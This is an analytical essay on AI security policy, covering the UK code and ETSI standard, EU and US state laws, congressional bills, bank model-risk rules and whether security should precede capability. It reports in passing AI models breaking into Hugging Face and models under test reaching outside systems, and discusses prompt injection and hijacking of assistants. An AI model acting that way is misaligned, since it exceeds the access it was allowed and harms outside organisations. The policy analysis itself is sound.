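Britain's approach is voluntary. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles, running from staff training to the disposal of old models. The government wrote the code partly as the basis for an international standard. It became one in December 2025 as *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body, ETSI. The standard keeps the 13 principles and much of the wording, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

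In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. A supplier following the standard *shall* put every model it releases through a security assessment, and the bank *shall* run its own tests before deployment. They *should* use independent testers. A bank and its supplier could therefore meet the standard without an independent tester ever attacking the assistant.

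Other requirements would help the bank directly. The assistant may have only the permissions it needs on other systems. If the supplier finds a threat it can't fix, such as prompt injection, it has to tell the bank, which then has to tell its staff. Developers must also document where they got public training data, because they will probably discover any poisoning only after training, "if at all".

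The standard is weaker on theft. It requires "proportionate" protections for weights that could be confidential. A company may consider cost and its own risk tolerance when choosing controls, so an SL2 company and an SL4 company could both claim to meet this requirement.

Following the ETSI standard doesn't create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act either. But the bank can make the standard binding without waiting for the EU or UK to do so, by writing it into its contract and changing "should" to "shall" for independent testing.

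### State laws on disclosure and incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company keeps insiders and outsiders from altering or taking the weights of unreleased models. The developer must then follow its framework, so commitments that were voluntary become enforceable. But the company chooses what to commit to, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A company that builds an assistant on another company's model has no such duty, so the law may not give the bank any information about its immediate supplier.

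New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the same $500 million threshold for New York, which has already opened registration for large developers. The version New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, would have barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this precondition for release and brought the law closer to California's.

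The states differ more on how quickly developers must report an incident. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours. A shorter deadline is useful if stolen weights or a hijacked model could harm other organisations, though a report written after three days will contain more guesses than one written after 15.

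California's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it quietly, the developer might not have to tell the state. The Senate bill on Pentagon suppliers would make the theft itself reportable.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU's limit for breaking Article 15 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A large developer is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions on security just to avoid a state fine, though it could lose customers after a public finding that it had lied about its security.

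Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Audits could make disclosure much more trustworthy if they don't become a formality.

### What the bills in Congress would block

Three proposals in Congress would go further, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). None had become law as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

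Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a strict precondition, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, the regulator could respond more freely to new kinds of danger, but developers would find its decisions harder to predict.

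The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, so its controls could apply before a model is ready for release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

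The power to block models, like the company frameworks and Executive Order 14409, depends on how dangerous a model is, so it might not cover a weak model that is easy to hijack. Liability could cover that case if a hijacked assistant harmed someone outside the company. It would also give developers a financial reason to prevent such attacks without requiring a regulator to set a pass mark.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its new term begins in January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft that no member has introduced.

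### How banking rules already condition deployment

Bank supervisors dealt with faulty models and unreliable suppliers long before banks could buy AI document assistants. Suppose a bank lends in both London and Frankfurt.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects banks that use their own models to calculate capital to keep an inventory of all their models, rank them by risk, and have people who didn't build a model validate it. This includes models bought from suppliers. The statement's definition of a model covers qualitative outputs, so a system that writes summaries of loan applications can count as a model. American supervisors had called for similar "effective challenge" by independent experts in 2011.

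The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to the Frankfurt bank since January 2025. Before signing a contract for the assistant, the bank must determine whether the assistant will support a critical or important function, investigate the supplier, and assess the risks. If the function is critical or important, the contract must give the bank rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank needs a plan for leaving the supplier. The contract must also state whether the supplier may subcontract the service. That should make a bank less likely to learn only after a breach, as Notion's users did, that another company was processing its prompts.

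These rules restrict deployment more directly than the state AI laws do, because the bank has to finish the work before it relies on the product. But the bank usually judges its own evidence, and supervisors give advance permission only in particular cases. In the EU, for example, a bank needs permission to use its own models to calculate capital requirements, and material changes to those models also need approval. Banks have worked with this process for years, which weakens the claim that prior approval of models is unworkable. However, approval is slow, and capital models change far less often than language models.

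The rules are also not fully suited to attacks on AI systems. Validators tend to check whether a model is accurate on realistic data, not whether an applicant can hijack it. The EU act requires selected large institutions to hire testers who imitate real attackers against live systems, normally at least once every three years. If the supplier replaces its model every three months, the bank could use twelve versions between tests, so it would need to run smaller tests of its own whenever the model changed.

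### Whether "appropriate" is too vague

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires "appropriate" security, Article 55 requires "adequate" security, and the British code calls for "proportionate" protections. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in both articles and argues for standards that connect the Act's legal terms to machine learning research. If attacks succeed against one supplier's assistant 0.5% of the time and against another's 10% of the time, both suppliers can call their security appropriate, and a bank comparing them can't refute either claim from the text of the law.

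Standards bodies answer that the detail belongs in standards. According to DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* reports a related complaint from organisations, which wanted more help putting the code into effect. The government commissioned a guide.

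Some vagueness in the law itself is sensible. A legal limit on attack success rates would mean little, because the rate depends heavily on how the test is run. A better rule would set conditions for the test, including what the attackers know and how long they get. The draft standard at least addresses attackers' knowledge, but the objection still applies until this standard or a similar one is final.

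### Whether compliance replaces protection

A company can also satisfy a rule without becoming safer. It might document its training data, appoint a responsible manager and commission an easy test, while leaving the assistant able to read every customer's file. Saeri and colleagues note that companies may also treat public disclosure as "symbolic compliance". They estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risks, which suggests that many won't disclose any unless they are required to.

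The British code states that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems despite the controls, and tells companies to keep monitoring them. The AI Office's powers to inspect premises and bring in independent experts partly address this remaining risk, because they let officials compare the paperwork with the system. How much they help depends on how often the office uses them and whether it can hire people who know how to attack a model.

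Some evidence from another field suggests that compulsory disclosure changes behaviour. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after the government made them report their emissions. Disclosure may work less well for security. A company can measure its emissions fairly reliably, but it can't report a theft it hasn't noticed, and publishing the details of a weakness may help attackers.

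## Whether security must come before capability

A bank can set conditions for its own document assistant, but it cannot decide whether the developer secures one model before training a stronger one. Some people think developers should be required to do so, because more capable systems are worth more to attackers and do more harm when compromised. They add that defenses against state attackers take longer to build than the next model, and that some losses are permanent, such as the theft of model weights. They conclude that evidence of security should be checked before each increase in a system's capability or in what it may read or do.

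### Who wants security first

In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security "must stay ahead" of the risks. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the whole industry should have to show "that sufficient safeguards are in place" before going past each new threshold of capability.

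The proposal suggests tracking capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that companies comply, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the principle but fair about its present effect. The rule also requires a measure of how well a developer guards its model, which perplexity doesn't provide.

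Officials have used similar language about AI agents. In guidance issued in May 2026, six agencies in the Five Eyes countries, including the Pentagon's National Security Agency, called monitoring, human oversight and clear accountability "essential prerequisites". ASIS, an association of security professionals, quotes the passage.

*AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told companies whose models could become weapons "to be careful and thoughtful". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told Michael to set up a board that can waive the Pentagon's own testing rules. Urging developers to be careful is compatible with allowing these waivers if the only worry is that criminals will misuse the models, but the two are harder to reconcile if an enemy might steal or hijack the military's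 copy.

### More valuable targets

Gekker and colleagues write that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets, which makes theft and data poisoning more likely. Their argument is convincing for theft, although a stolen model loses much of its value within months as open-weight models catch up.

For hijacking, capability matters less than access. An old model that can open every loan file and send email could do the bank more harm than the newest model with neither permission. Still, people tend to give better models more to do. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe how US Central Command used Claude, through the software company Palantir's Maven system, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. That is one every 86 seconds. They also cite a later figure of 5,000 in a day. If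 checking a target took one person ten minutes, checking 5,000 would keep about 35 people busy around the clock:

(5,000 × 10 minutes) / 1,440 minutes ≈ 35

Neither figure shows that anyone skipped a check. But a corrupted model working at that pace could make many errors before anyone noticed a pattern. This step in the argument therefore holds in defence mainly because capable models get more consequential work.

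### How long protection takes

Vetting Anthropic for a facility clearance took 18 months. A developer that releases a model every three months could release six in that time. Security work also slowed OpenAI in August, when moving research jobs to stricter isolation caused "great cost and delays". Many jobs were still waiting when the company wrote about it.

However, much of this work can protect the next model too, including a vetted workforce, a guarded building and an isolated network. The developer has to repeat the tests that depend on the model, such as measuring how easily a hostile document can hijack it, but those take weeks rather than years. The claim that protecting a model takes longer than building one therefore applies most the first time a developer tries to reach a given security level. After that, the developer mainly has to keep up with better attackers.

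OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, so that protection grows along with capability. This could shorten the wait considerably, but the defending models may share the weaknesses of the models they monitor.

Delaying development doesn't by itself protect a developer against attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues argue that no single company can handle these threats, and want governments to share classified intelligence and pay for security measures that companies can't justify commercially. Without that help, a developer that paused for a year might still fall short of SL5.

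### Losses that can't be undone

Stolen model weights and an exposed informant are permanent losses, unlike a stolen password, which can be changed. This difference is real, but it supports a narrower rule than "secure the whole system first".

The Five Eyes guidance applies such a rule to agents. According to the technology news site TechInformed, the guidance recommends human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system, opening an outbound network connection or deleting critical records. It also recommends quarantining requests to delete logs until a person has reviewed them. The bank could follow this advice with an assistant it doesn't fully trust, because the assistant could still summarise files while a clerk approves anything permanent.

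An approval screen can't protect a model's weights, because a thief can copy the file without using the assistant. The case for putting security first is therefore strongest for the developer's own computers, before training begins. It is weaker for a customer, who can often separate reversible actions from irreversible ones.

Even if every step so far is right, the conclusion follows only if waiting does less harm than it prevents, and supporters of faster deployment deny that it does.

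### The Pentagon's case for speed

In the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He expects military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future and wants officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and to make a supplier's ability to support this a primary criterion in buying. Michael's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth listed network authorisations and "test and evaluation" among the obstacles to remove.

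The list of obstacles matters more for security than Hegseth's sentence about alignment, which isn't literally about spies or hackers, because the list includes the checks that would catch a weak system. The board can't override laws passed by Congress, so it can't remove the security framework for AI suppliers that Congress ordered in December 2025.

Supporters of putting security first should take seriously Hegseth's argument that models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". If so, an office that spends a year testing a new model may spend that year using an older one that is easier to hijack. Replayed injection attacks did succeed much less often against Gemini 3 Pro than against its predecessor. But newer models aren't always safer, as Fable 5.1's hacking safeguard showed, so testing is still needed to find out whether a particular one is.

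*Inkstick*, a foreign policy magazine, objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is nearly right, though Hegseth also ordered metrics for "mission impact", on which an unreliable system should score badly. But none of the metrics in the memo counts successful attacks or the time it takes to repair a flaw, so a program manager could score well with a system whose data an enemy was already reading.

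The civilian version of the argument concerns ordinary office work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* points out that AI can help draft contracts in hours instead of weeks and predict when aircraft need maintenance. As its workforce shrinks, the Pentagon could end up with too few people to work the old way and no AI to do the work instead. These harms are real, but they come mostly from delaying fairly low-risk uses.

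### Rivals who won't wait

A developer that pauses to strengthen its security gives its rivals time to advance. OpenAI wants shared rules partly for this reason, and called its September pause "a real competitive cost". Hegseth has the same worry about foreign armed forces, which are not bound by any shared rule.

But rivals can also steal the lead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer is six months ahead of a rival and hardening takes two months. If the rival has a 50% chance of stealing an unprotected model and a 10% chance of stealing a protected one, and theft wipes out the lead, the expected lead is

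6 × 0.5 = 3 months without hardening

4 × 0.9 = 3.6 months with hardening

If the chance of theft is only 20% when the developer hurries and 5% when it puts security first, the developer does better by hurrying, with 4.8 months against 3.8. Competition can therefore be a reason for either choice, depending on how likely theft is, which outsiders can't measure.

### Defenders who need the strongest models

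Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, makes the best practical case for speed. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, its staff had to feed attack commands and malicious code to an AI model for analysis. Safety controls on the commercial models they tried blocked the work because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

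Ondrejka argues that attackers use stolen accounts, leaked models or whatever else works, while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement and audit. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells AI planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges that the company would benefit from the rules he wants.

In his example, Hugging Face's problem came from filters against misuse, not from a requirement to protect a model's weights or test it against prompt injection first. Ondrejka also concedes the sceptic's main point, that anyone who can reconstruct an attack can build one, and accepts that an intruder could steal an approved defender's credentials. He wants verified access for defenders and a government test range with named owners, firm deadlines and authority over purchases. In his view, a commander is better off if a tool fails in testing than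 in a crisis. So he supports both fast access for vetted defenders and assurance for the tools they rely on.

### Perfect security and learning from use

A workable security condition would name an attacker, a test and the result a model must achieve before it can advance. Requiring complete security would stop all models permanently, because even SL5 might fail against a determined state and prompt injection may never be eliminated. Hardly anyone proposes such a rule. But a condition with no stated pass mark carries a similar risk, since officials could use it to block a system indefinitely or to approve it too easily.

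Supporters of speed also point out that use reveals flaws that tests miss. Hegseth wants to put AI in operators' hands, collect feedback in days, and update systems faster than an enemy can adapt. Some evidence supports this view. Researchers found EchoLeak in a product that companies were already using, and the US testing centre found its attack on ChatGPT Agent after release.

In both cases, though, skilled people went looking. Ordinary users notice a wrong answer or a crash, but a quiet theft gives them nothing to report. The three hosting companies hadn't noticed the break-ins that Dragos detected. Ondrejka mentions a July report from Anthropic of three cases in which models under test had reached outside systems. Two of the affected organisations hadn't detected this themselves.

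Ondrejka also observes that military planning systems fail without obvious signs. People therefore learn less from experience with war plans than with the bank's summaries, which a loan officer can compare with the original.

Bad experiences with AI can also slow its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon had to clear away old barriers, but argue that a 30-day deadline cuts into the time for the evaluation that would show operators when a model fails. Operators stop trusting a model with unknown failings and work around it. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which suggests that security reviews are not the only thing holding it back. A shortage of staff may be another cause. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the office responsible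 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Filling the other seven would be a cheap way to increase checking and reduce delays.

### Widening access in stages

In his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz essay, Nguyen says speed and safeguards are both required and calls this the "harder middle path". It is harder because the government has to build its own means of checking, including independent evaluators, a test range and enough skilled staff.

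Requiring speed and safety together becomes a problem when the two conflict. Small Wars Journal notes that NSPM-11 assumes they can be "parallel processes rather than sequential gates". If the tests are unfinished on day 30, someone must choose between meeting the deadline and finishing them, and will usually choose the deadline because only the speed requirement has a date.

Staged access gives that person a better choice than yes or no. The Five Eyes agencies recommend expanding an agent's work step by step from low-risk tasks. A defence ministry might plan its document assistant like this:

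| What the assistant may do | Evidence needed before going further |
|---|---|
| Summarise published tenders, with no tools | It handles the staff's real questions, and somebody reads the logs |
| Read suppliers' bids and draft replies that a person sends | A red team that adapts its attacks fails for an agreed number of weeks |
| Read field reports on a separate, isolated network | A government red team with stolen passwords fails, and staff can work through a planned switch-off |

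On this plan, staff could have a new model for published material within 30 days while testing for the field reports continued. The Pentagon already restricts its AI tools according to how sensitive the data is. According to *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and Grok to its internal AI service in August and approved them for controlled unclassified information. It is much less restrictive about the number of users, since Hegseth wants the service to reach three million people.

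The absence of security incidents at one stage is weak evidence that the system will be secure at the next. A foreign intelligence service has no reason to attack an assistant that reads only published tenders, and may prefer to save its best method until the assistant handles the field reports. Each stage therefore needs its own attack test. The ministry also has to be willing to go back a stage, which is difficult once staff rely on the tool.

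### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose the bank can release its assistant now or spend six months hardening it. All the figures here are invented. Without hardening, the assistant has a 5% chance each year of causing a $400 million loss. Hardening cuts that to 2%. Over three years of use, the expected saving is

(0.05 − 0.02) × 3 × $400 million = $36 million

If the six-month delay costs the bank $12 million in lost work, hardening first is worth $24 million. With a loss of $50 million instead, the saving is

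(0.05 − 0.02) × 3 × $50 million = $4.5 million

and the bank would lose $7.5 million by waiting. The break-even loss is about $133 million.

Adding up the yearly chances assumes that the loss can happen more than once, but one set of weights can be stolen only once. The chance of theft over three years is therefore 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% without hardening and 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% with it. The saving on a $400 million loss falls slightly, to $33.5 million.

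The bank could also release a limited version while it works on the full one. Suppose that version recovers half the cost of the delay ($6 million) and has a 5% yearly chance of causing a $20 million loss. Over six months, that adds an expected loss of $0.5 million. The table compares each choice with releasing the full assistant now.

| Choice | If the large loss is $400 million | If it is $50 million |
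|---|---|---|
| Harden first, release nothing until then | $24 million better | $7.5 million worse |
| Release a limited version while hardening | $29.5 million better | $2 million worse |

With these numbers, staging is better than a complete wait in both cases, but hardening still isn't worthwhile when little is at stake. A bank whose assistant summarises public documents should probably release it without hardening it first.

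The result also depends on whose losses are counted. If $300 million of the $400 million loss falls on customers and other companies, the bank saves only $9 million by hardening and has a financial reason to skip it, even though everyone together would be $24 million better off if it waited. Developers have the same problem, since other people may bear much of the harm from stolen weights. This is a good argument for having someone other than the owner set the condition.

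### Where the method strains

Nobody knows the yearly chance of a loss, and experience is little help in estimating it. A bank with a 5% yearly risk has an 86% chance of getting through three years without a loss, and a bank with a 2% risk has a 94% chance, so three loss-free years barely distinguish the two.

It is more useful to work backwards. With a $400 million loss and a $12 million delay, hardening pays if it reduces the yearly chance by more than one percentage point:

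$12 million / (3 × $400 million) = 0.01

The bank's security team may not know whether the risk is 5%, but it can argue sensibly about whether six months' work would prevent one such disaster in every hundred years of use. If honest estimates of the reduction in risk range from half a percentage point to five points, the saving would be between $6 million and $60 million, and the calculation can't settle the matter.

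Irreversible losses cause a different problem. An expected-value calculation treats a 1% chance of losing $400 million as equal to a certain loss of $4 million. A large bank might accept that, but a small supplier with $100 million in assets shouldn't, because the first such loss would bankrupt it before later good years could make up for it. The ministry can't include an informant's death in the calculation at all, because it can't put a dollar value on it.

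Waiting also keeps options open, since the bank can release the assistant later but can't take back leaked information. That is a reason to require more before release than the calculation alone would justify. In a war, however, the harm from delay can be just as permanent, because a unit that loses a battle for lack of a working system can't refight it six months later.

### What the two sides disagree about

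Both sides accept that theft and delay are harmful. They disagree partly about how fast developers can build protection. If OpenAI is right that models will soon do most of the security work, a developer might harden each new model in weeks, and putting security first would cause little delay. But protection against states will take years if it still depends on guarded buildings, new hardware and vetted staff. Companies could help to settle this by publishing how long each move to a higher security level took. OpenAI's unfinished migration in August suggests that the slower estimate is more accurate, at least for the first attempt.

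They also disagree about how much harm delay does, which the supporters of speed should have done more to estimate. Hegseth's memo doesn't estimate the harm of waiting a month for any particular task. That harm must vary enormously. Hugging Face could have lost days in the middle of an attack, while an office that gets a slightly better drafting tool in March instead of February loses very little. A single 30-day target for both makes sense only if every delay is dangerous.

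The last disagreement is over whether tight permissions can substitute for a secure model. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better permission systems for agents third in importance, ahead of confidential computing. High hopes for permissions seem justified for data leaks and unauthorised actions, but permissions don't protect weights on a developer's computers or ensure that an answer is true. An assistant with no tools can still wrongly tell an analyst that a road is clear, and a patrol will drive down that road if the analyst believes it.
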